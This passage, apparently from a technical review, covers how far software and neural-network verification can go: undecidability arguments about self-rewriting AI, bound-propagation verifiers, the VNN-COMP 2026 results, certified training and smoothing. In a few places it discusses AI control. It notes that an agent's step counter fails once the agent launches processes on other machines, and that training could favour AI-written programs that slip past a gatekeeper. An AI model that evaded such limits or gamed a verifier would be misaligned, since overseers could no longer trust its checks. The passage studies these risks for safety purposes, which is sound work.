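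The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on small finite-state machines, for which he could compute the exact answer. The crude rule "admit a machine only if it contains no forbidden action anywhere" accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, *O* equals *P* and no suitable *A* exists.

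He also measured how often short tests miss unsafe behaviour in ordinary programs. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran each for a limited number of steps. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Across the whole collection, the test missed two unsafe programs at 64 steps and none at 128 steps or more.

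Longer tests did not remove the errors for confidentiality. At every limit tried, up to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length. Each program wrongly rejected at the longest limit published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run had always published more of it when the test stopped.

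The experiment suggests that hard cases are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. But Pérez-Acle excluded programs from the error counts if he couldn't establish their true status, and those programs probably include the hardest cases. Code that an AI system writes for a purpose is also quite different from random instructions.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. He argues that no fully general system, meaning one that can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction, can be certified as permanently safe. He first titled the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* and has since retitled it *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.

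For a system that stays fixed, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem of 1953. It states that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. He concludes that no verifier for such systems can be sound, complete and fast. This is correct, but a verifier that gives up completeness, as the Linux verifier does, can still be useful.

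His result on self-modification is weaker than he claims. He considers a fixed update rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. From this he infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers on every input, and the update makes it run forever on every input except 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that its successor won't be.

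The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose the current version harmlessly answers every request with a fixed number *e*, and the update replaces it with a program that simulates machine number *e* and misbehaves if that machine stops. Predicting whether the successor is safe then requires solving the halting problem. A developer who permits arbitrary updates must expect such cases. Accepting only updates that come with a safety proof avoids them, but also rejects some good updates.

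Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes must examine a finite sample of behaviour, so a system can always misbehave outside the sample. This holds for testing but not for a verifier that reads code, as the induction checks show. He adds that a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, and so needs its own supervisor. But a procedure that checks proofs can be much simpler than the system that finds them, so the chain of supervisors can end with a proof checker.

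Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also draw these stronger conclusions in a journal article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But the theorems show only that a general-purpose machine can run programs whose behaviour no procedure predicts in every case, not that a given machine is running one. For example, a general-purpose computer is predictable when it runs a program that counts to ten and stops.

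### Building only what one can verify

The main reply to all these results is that engineers do not have to accept arbitrary programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and propose to avoid its limits by building systems from a finite stock of components proved to have the desired property, combined only by operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

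This works well for halting. A feed-forward neural network, which passes data once through a fixed series of layers, performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. Each layer finishes, so the whole network does too. It also works for a simple limit on the output. If the last operation forces every value to lie between 0 and 1, the network can never return 1.7, whatever it has learned.

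The method is much more limited when the claim depends on what the network has learned. No single layer of a traffic-sign network has the property "recognises stop signs", so the combining operations have no such property to preserve. Only the trained network as a whole can have it, so the whole network must be verified.

Melo and colleagues argue that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This is true for a network whose input has a fixed length of *L* bits, because one can try all 2^*L* inputs, but it is false when input length is unlimited. Pérez-Acle's counterexample is a program that takes a number *n*, simulates another program *M* on a fixed input *w* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it never returns 1 exactly when *M* never stops on *w*, so a general method for checking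 that property would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

Gumbau Mezquita raises another objection to the proposal. He grants that one can check a single finite system, but points out that a claim about all finite systems is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. An engineer who deploys one controller needs a proof about that controller only. The objection matters if the controller could later turn itself into any other finite system, but a design rule can forbid that.

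Loops cause more trouble in practice. A language model computes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each computation halts. The surrounding software cuts off the reply after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop in which the model plans, uses tools and reads the results, and this loop may have no limit. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can then disappear and suggest a global step counter to restore it. The counter has to cover everything the agent starts, since stopping the agent after a thousand steps doesn't stop a process it launched on another machine. If the agent can write and run code, the budget theorem also applies, because that code can include a copy of the verifier.

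They also suggest giving the system a goal with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. This guarantees halting only if the system pursues that goal, and they begin their paper by asking whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified.

Even when a claim is decidable, trying every input is infeasible. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, which a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach in two weeks. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but if each is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, and the same machine would need about 5 × 10²² years to try them at one combination per step. Melo and colleagues call trying every input intractable and prefer to run a judging function on every output and replace those that fail. This is a form of run-time enforcement, and it still depends on someone specifying the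 judging function correctly.

Verifiers for neural networks instead reason about many inputs at once, but they too face theoretical limits. Großmann (2026) collects the main ones in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a position paper in preprint. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method is fast on every instance. Today's language models are built on the transformer design, and verifying one simplified kind of transformer can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

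Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable, a much milder position than his title. Worst-case results show that hard-to-verify networks exist, but not that training produces them. Ordinary training doesn't tend to favour networks that defeat a verifier, but training that rewarded an AI system for getting its programs past a gatekeeper might well favour programs that the gatekeeper wrongly accepts.

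## Proving a property on one bounded region of inputs

A neural network verifier calculates with whole sets of inputs instead of trying them one at a time. The set is usually a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each input number. The verifier works out a second set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from inputs in the box. If everything in the second set satisfies the property being checked, the verifier has proved the property for every input in the box.

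Most networks alternate two kinds of operation. One multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, and the other bends the result. The most common bend is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). A network with one input and two such units (neurons) is small enough to check by hand:

*y* = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1)

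The claim is that *y* ≤ 1.5 for every *x* between 0 and 2. It is true because *y* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. A verifier doesn't have the graph, so it has to prove the claim by calculation.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

1. *x* lies between 0 and 2, so *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1.
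2. relu(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and relu(*x* − 1) between 0 and 1.
3. *y* is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier has to return "unknown". For *y* to reach 2, the first neuron would have to receive *x* = 2 while the second received an *x* of 1 or less. That can't happen because both neurons receive the same *x*, but the intervals don't record this.

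The range from −1 to 2 is loose but not wrong, and that is enough for soundness. Researchers call the general technique abstract interpretation. It replaces each operation *T* of the network with an operation *T*# on descriptions of sets, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the condition that *T*# must satisfy:

*T*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*T*#(*a*)) for every description *a*

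Here γ(*a*) is the set of points that *a* describes. The new description must include every point the real operation could produce. If this holds for each layer, it holds for the whole network, so a proof about the final description also applies to the network.

### Keeping track of the shared input

A zonotope is a better description because it records where each number came from. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. For a single quantity, this is just a convoluted way to write an interval, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, but it helps when two quantities share a symbol.

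In the example, *x* = 1 + *e*₁. The first neuron's input is never negative, so relu(*x*) is exactly 1 + *e*₁. The second neuron's input is *e*₁, which can have either sign, so the verifier encloses the bend between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the error:

relu(*x* − 1) = *e*₁/2 + 1/4 + *e*₂/4

Subtracting gives *y* = 3/4 + *e*₁/2 − *e*₂/4, which ranges from 0 to 1.5. This is just enough to prove the claim.

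CROWN, the method behind several of today's leading verifiers, also bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, but the lines need not be parallel. It then substitutes them into the formula for the output until only the input is left. For relu(*x* − 1) with *x* between 0 and 2, the upper line is *x*/2, and the lower line can be α(*x* − 1) for any slope α from 0 to 1. The network subtracts this neuron, so its lower line limits *y* from above:

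*y* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 1) = (1 − α)*x* + α ≤ 2 − α

A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2, no better than intervals. A slope of 1/2 gives 1.5, and a slope of 1 gives 1, which is the true maximum. The upper line gives *y* ≥ *x*/2 ≥ 0, so CROWN with a slope of 1 finds the exact range. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for good slopes by trial and improvement without invalidating the proof, as α-CROWN does.

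### Branch and bound

Larger networks have thousands of bends, and the slack around them adds up. Suppose two neurons both compute relu(*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. If the verifier encloses each neuron separately between straight lines, as is standard, the best upper bound it can prove on the output is 1/2, whatever slopes it chooses.

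Splitting the problem removes the slack. If *x* is at least 0, both neurons output *x* and the difference is 0. If *x* is at most 0, both neurons output 0. Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Calculate bounds for the region. If they prove the condition, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample. If there is one, the claim is false.
3. Otherwise, cut the region in two and treat each part in the same way.

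Proving the claim on every part proves it for the whole region. In the first example, cutting the region at *x* = 1 gives two easy parts. From 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *x*. From 1 to 2, both neurons pass their inputs on unchanged, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Over the whole region, *y* therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

The cut works so well because the verifier kept the expressions in *x*. With intervals alone, the part from 1 to 2 still gives an upper bound of 2, and the verifier has to cut again at 1.5 to bring the bound on both pieces down to 1.5. Extra cuts take little computation with a single input. But a small colour photograph, 32 pixels by 32, has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

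For images, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons. Each split creates one branch where a chosen neuron's input is at least 0 and another where it is at most 0. The neuron is linear within each branch. Once every neuron in a branch is linear, the whole network is linear there, and linear programming (a standard way to optimise a linear formula under linear constraints) finds its exact maximum. This makes branch and bound complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

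The work of verification depends mainly on how many neurons can still bend within the region, and two networks that compute the same function can differ in this number. Relusplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs by replacing neurons that don't bend with ones that do. For instance, it can replace a neuron whose output *z* is always positive with relu(*z* − 1) − relu(1 − *z*) + 1, which still equals *z* but has two relu terms that bend at *z* = 1.

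### Why exact verification is NP-complete

If *n* neurons can bend in a region, there are up to 2^*n* combinations of cases. Bounds often rule out most of them early, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be confirmed quickly with the right hint. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

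The proof turns 3-SAT, a famous hard puzzle, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression relu(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when the example clause fails and 0 when it holds. Every other clause has a similar expression. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these expressions, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds.

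The network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which would allow a variable to be half true. A second output detects this by summing relu(*x*) − relu(2*x* − 1) over all the variables, since that expression is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. The claim to verify is that no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A counterexample is exactly a solution to the puzzle, so a fast, complete verifier would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

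Given a list of which neurons are on and which are off, linear programming can quickly check whether a counterexample matches that pattern. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore in NP as well as NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete. The hardness argument needs only one hidden layer, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) likewise describes two-layer networks as already hard. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the hardness result to explain why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

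In practice, verification tools can handle small networks built from 3-SAT formulas. One benchmark in this year's verification contest consists of 100 such networks, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and four tools solved all of them.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The VNN-COMP contest is the best public record of what verifiers can do. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Each tool ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits within each benchmark usually totaled about six hours or less.

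A tool earns 10 points for a correct "proved" verdict or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score proportionally less, so the maximum total is 2,400.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They run each counterexample through the network themselves, and as of this year its input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly, with no allowance for rounding. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a "proved" verdict currently comes with no evidence, so it stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

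| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, also came first in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new. A team at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months, and it finished second with no recorded wrong verdict.

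SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, calculates CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if the bounds are too loose. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Much of the gap in proofs is probably because α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound and SuperSimple doesn't, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and has no results on some benchmarks.

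α,β-CROWN's total amounts to 94 per cent of the problems, but this figure says little about networks in general. Nearly a third of the problems are the sentence boxes of the safeNLP benchmark, which concern classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Elsewhere, proposers removed problems that were too easy. The networks also fail many of the checks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 safeNLP problems, and in 662 of them, or 61 per cent, the classifier got some point in the box wrong, though not necessarily a real sentence. The designers had trained these classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes.

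On the traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any of the 45 specifications. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remain unresolved. In contrast, three tools solved all 186 problems on the ACAS Xu aircraft-advisory networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, although some of the original checks had run for days.

The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all the specifications for it, but there are only 18, each about one image, so the result is less of an advance in scale than the network's size suggests. The specifications range from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values, and the proposer chose the pixels at random. Vibecheck proved 16 of them, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

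Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The traffic-sign networks have fewer than 2 million parameters, and nobody has proved any property of them in this contest. A huge network is manageable if the allowed change to the input is so small that few neurons can behave nonlinearly.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training calculates bounds on the network's outputs over a box around each training image and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network learns to give the right answer and to keep its bounds tight.

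The table gives two figures for each of six networks that Kaulen trained for the contest. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 200 classes respectively. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can move up or down by at most 2.

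| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

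The first network classifies about five in six images correctly, and the verifier can certify about two in three. Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers standard accuracy by 26 percentage points, so the network that resists larger changes is much worse at classifying unaltered photographs.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. These timeouts used about 35 days of computing time without producing a result. They also make it harder to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is nearly 6 points lower than the standard-width one's, but if all the unfinished proofs succeeded, the wide network would lead by 74.61 per cent to 72.62 per cent. Kaulen argues that verification time has become a major bottleneck, because better training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the guarantee.

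He selected 60 of these tasks for the contest, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11, which left 22 open.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network without analyzing the network's internals. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random noise to every input value, runs the network on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common output. Even if the network's output changes abruptly between nearby images, the share of runs that give each output changes only gradually, because nearby images look much alike once noise is added.

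Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into an exact guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the old network answers "stop sign" on noisy copies of the image with probability *p*, where *p* is more than 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier answers "stop sign" for every image within distance

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of it lies. Distance means the square root of the summed squares of the changes. In the worst possible network with the same *p*, all the "stop sign" answers lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the image moves a distance *d* straight towards the other side. The probability of "stop sign" then drops from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as *d* is less than *R*. For any other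 network with the same *p*, it drops by no more than this.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so it is estimated by sampling. If the network answers "stop sign" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, then *p* is at least 0.989 with 99.9 per cent confidence. If input values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, *R* is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. In a 32-by-32 colour image, that covers changing every value at once by up to 2.6 steps out of 255, or a single value by up to 146 steps.

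The certificate covers every image within that distance, as a bound-propagation proof would, but it has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false because of sampling error. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at this confidence should allow for an average of up to ten false certificates.

The method works for a network of any size or design because it needs only the network's outputs. But the example took 100,000 runs for one image, and the noise tends to make classification less accurate. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an engineer who certifies it and then deploys the original network has no guarantee.

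Two tools in the contest, NNV and n2v, also offer a sampling method for networks too large for their exact methods. The sampling method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that likewise gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Transformers and language models

Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of plain ReLU networks. Their central operation, attention, lets each part of the input use information from the others. It compares pairs of lists of numbers by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these sums into positive weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to take a weighted average.

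Both steps make verification harder. Attention multiplies two uncertain numbers, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a known weight. If *p* and *q* each lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear lower bounds on *pq* are 0 and *p* + *q* − 1, and the tightest upper bounds are *p* and *q*. At *p* = *q* = 1/2, the true product is 1/4, but these bounds allow anything from 0 to 1/2. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of linear bounds for these products, with parameters that can be adjusted much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

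Interval arithmetic bounds each softmax weight separately, so it ignores the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Suppose attention averages two values that both equal 10, with one weight between 0.6 and 0.8 and the other between 0.2 and 0.4. The average must be 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 8 to 12. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) therefore expresses all the softmax weights in a shared set of symbols. The paper claims to be the first sound treatment of softmax over sets, which is doubtful because PyRAT's developers already list softmax among the functions their tool can bound.

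Richer sets are another option. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, note that plain zonotopes can't capture softmax precisely, and that existing versions that do so need exponential time. The paper uses Lagrangian duality, an optimisation technique, to try to avoid the exponential running time.

The contest's transformer benchmark, ViT, gives an idea of what these methods can handle. It uses two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The classifiers classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Each of the 200 problems allows a change of 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved and took first place on this benchmark. But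 the designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so the contest had little chance of catching a false proof.

For models that write text, the most concrete result comes from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). It examines whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, keeps the same preferred next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and tracking how each token's score responds to the change would take too much computation, so the method builds detailed bounds for only a limited number of them.

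The method's guarantee is weaker than a proof because it estimates how large its approximation errors can be and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Tests exposed false certificates when the factor was 1.5. With a factor of 2, they found none in 450 cases covering GPT-2 and a much smaller model. However, the headline success rate at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54 to 40 per cent. A safety factor chosen because the tests then pass may still be too small for untested cases.

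Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard implementations of interval bounds and CROWN keep the network's weights and the coefficients of all the bounding lines on a single processor. They spread this data across several processors by adapting techniques used to train large models. The developers of NeuralSAT have proposed ZonoGPT, which their paper's title describes as a step towards "an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models" (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026). None of the contest benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a text-generating model.

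Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only small numerical changes around one piece of text, while people who worry about a chatbot usually want a claim about everything a user might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are strings to check a claim for all strings up to a given length. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification has to restrict the claim to sets of strings that a compact rule can describe.

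## Extending the result from checked regions to the whole input domain

Kaulen's first CIFAR-10 network reached a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at a radius of 2/255. This figure rests on 6,604 separate proofs, each about one of the 10,000 test images, and none of them covers a new photograph. The test images are a sample, so if new photographs come from the same source, about 66 per cent of them should pass the same check, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. This estimate doesn't show which ones will pass, and it doesn't apply to photographs from a different source.

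Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, tested how well such estimates carry over to new images. For each image, they searched for the largest change that a network provably tolerates. On twelve networks that classify handwritten digits, they found no significant difference between training and test images, which supports extrapolating to new digits from the same collection. But for eleven of the twelve networks, the tolerances fitted a log-normal distribution, which has no lower bound above zero. If that distribution also describes new images, then for any size of change, however small, a fraction of them will not tolerate it. For CIFAR-10, complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable distributions.

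### Covering the domain with boxes

To replace the estimate with a proof, one can divide the whole input domain into boxes and check each one. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and ten intervals per input, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes. At one second per box, a single machine needs about 28 hours. For the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same division produces 10³⁰⁷² boxes. Boxes four colour steps wide around each of the 10,000 test images together cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of the input domain.

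Nearly all of that space is meaningless noise that nobody needs a network to classify. But a verifier needs a formula that separates noise from photographs to skip the noise, and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) points out that such a formula generally doesn't exist.

Even covering the whole domain with boxes would not prove local robustness everywhere, because any box that crosses a boundary between two answers fails the check. Covering works better when the claim specifies which answers are acceptable in each box, as the aircraft requirements do. A verifier can then often use bound propagation to prove the claim for a large box at once, and split only the difficult parts.

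### Rounding inputs to a grid

Engineers can also change the system so that it has fewer inputs to check. Suppose a rounding step *r* moves every input *x* to the nearest point on a grid before it reaches the network *f*. The system then computes *f*(*r*(*x*)), and the network receives only grid points. There are finitely many of these, so a computer can run the network on every one and compare each output with the required one. This works for any network design and needs no bounds on the neurons. But the number of grid points grows with the number of input variables just as the number of boxes does, so the method suits only systems with few input variables.

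Safety Nets add a lookup table to this idea. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built them for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that advise aircraft to turn or to climb and descend. HCAS is modelled on an early prototype of ACAS Xu. In both systems, a large table already gives the right advisory at every grid point, and the networks serve as a compressed copy of it. The construction has four steps:

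1. Train a network on every grid point. It never has to generalise, so overfitting does no harm.
2. Run the trained network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the one in the original table.
3. Store every point where they differ, together with the right advisory, in a smaller lookup table.
4. In flight, round the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point. If the lookup table contains that point, issue the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

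The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point no matter how poorly the network learned, though a worse network requires a longer lookup table.

HCAS uses 40 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time to closest approach. Each has three inputs (distance, bearing and relative heading) on a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points. VCAS uses nine networks with four inputs and about 4 million grid points each. The last column of the table gives the size of a plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point, a comparison that Christensen and colleagues don't make.

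| System | Grid points in total | Points the networks get right | Networks + lookup table | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 + 1.54 = 4.76 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 + 221.40 ≈ 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both systems respond in under 0.1 milliseconds, well within the available time of about a second. Christensen and colleagues also emphasise that the grid helps with certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to limit how much worse a network may perform on unseen inputs, and statistical limits are usually too loose for large networks. On the grid, the limit is zero because there are no unseen inputs.

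Christensen and colleagues' claim about memory is weaker. They report savings of one to three orders of magnitude, but they compare their Safety Nets with a table of at least 4 GiB built for the much larger real system. A Safety Net rounds to the grid and returns only an advisory, and a plain list does the same in less space. They estimate that a more compact lookup table would shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the list. Compression should matter more at full scale. The real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each subsystem, too many for a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, but they have not built a Safety Net of that size.

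The guarantee applies to the rounded situation, which can differ from the real one. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the system may treat another aircraft as up to 4.5 degrees from its true bearing. Damour and colleagues (2021) proved that an earlier Safety Net agreed with the table over the continuous regions between grid points. Their proof used 304,000 boxes, but covered only one time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft. In both versions, "correct" means that the system agrees with the table. Determining whether following the table keeps aircraft apart requires analyzing the closed loop.

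### Comparing two copies of the network

Image classifiers have too many inputs to cover with a grid, but a verifier can sometimes prove a claim about the whole domain directly. Many such claims compare two runs of the network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to check them with an ordinary verifier by building one larger network. Its first part generates every allowed pair of inputs, two copies of the original network process the pair, and the last part computes a score that is at least 0 exactly when the outputs satisfy the claim. The verifier then has to prove only that the score is never negative.

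Monotonicity is one claim of this kind. For example, a higher income must never lower a loan applicant's score if everything else stays the same. Boetius and Leue's printed definition omits the last condition, so the other inputs can differ too. Only a network that ignores those other inputs could satisfy this definition, so anyone who uses it should add the condition.

Another is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the output can change:

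|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *K* · |*x* − *x*′| for all *x* and *x*′

With such a bound, a few tests can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. Take the network *y* = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1) again, and the claim that *y* ≤ 1.5 for every *x* between 0 and 2. The output never changes faster than the input, so *K* = 1. Testing *x* = 0.5 gives *y* = 0.5, and testing *x* = 1.5 gives *y* = 1. Every other input in this range is within 0.5 of one of these two, so its output is at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which proves the claim. With the looser bound *K* = 2, which comes from adding up the sizes of the weights, these two tests are not enough.

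In 3,072 dimensions, the number of tests becomes unmanageable, as the number of boxes did. A Lipschitz bound can still be used to check one input at a time. If no score changes by more than *K* times the change in the input, and the top score leads the next by *m*, then no change smaller than *m*/(2*K*) can alter the answer. A network can apply this rule to each input as it arrives and answer "not sure" when the lead is too small. Boetius and Leue give a version of global robustness that allows for this extra answer. A network can satisfy it for every possible input, including noise, but satisfying it doesn't show that the network is useful, because a network that always answers "not sure" satisfies it too.

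### Claims about confident predictions

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* tests global claims that apply only above a confidence threshold. The researchers trained four networks, with up to 50 neurons each, on records about credit, income, law students and criminal defendants, then ran the verifier Marabou on two copies of each network. Marabou verified that the credit network, which is right 71 per cent of the time, is robust at confidences above 0.75, even when the two inputs can be far apart. Below 0.7, it found counterexamples.

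The fairness results were less reassuring. The network for criminal defendants was trained on data on COMPAS, a commercial tool with which judges and parole officers assess the risk of reoffending. Marabou found counterexamples to fairness by gender at every confidence threshold. It proved fairness by ethnicity only above a confidence of 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours. In one counterexample, the network was 96.9 per cent confident in a prediction that changed with the defendant's ethnicity.

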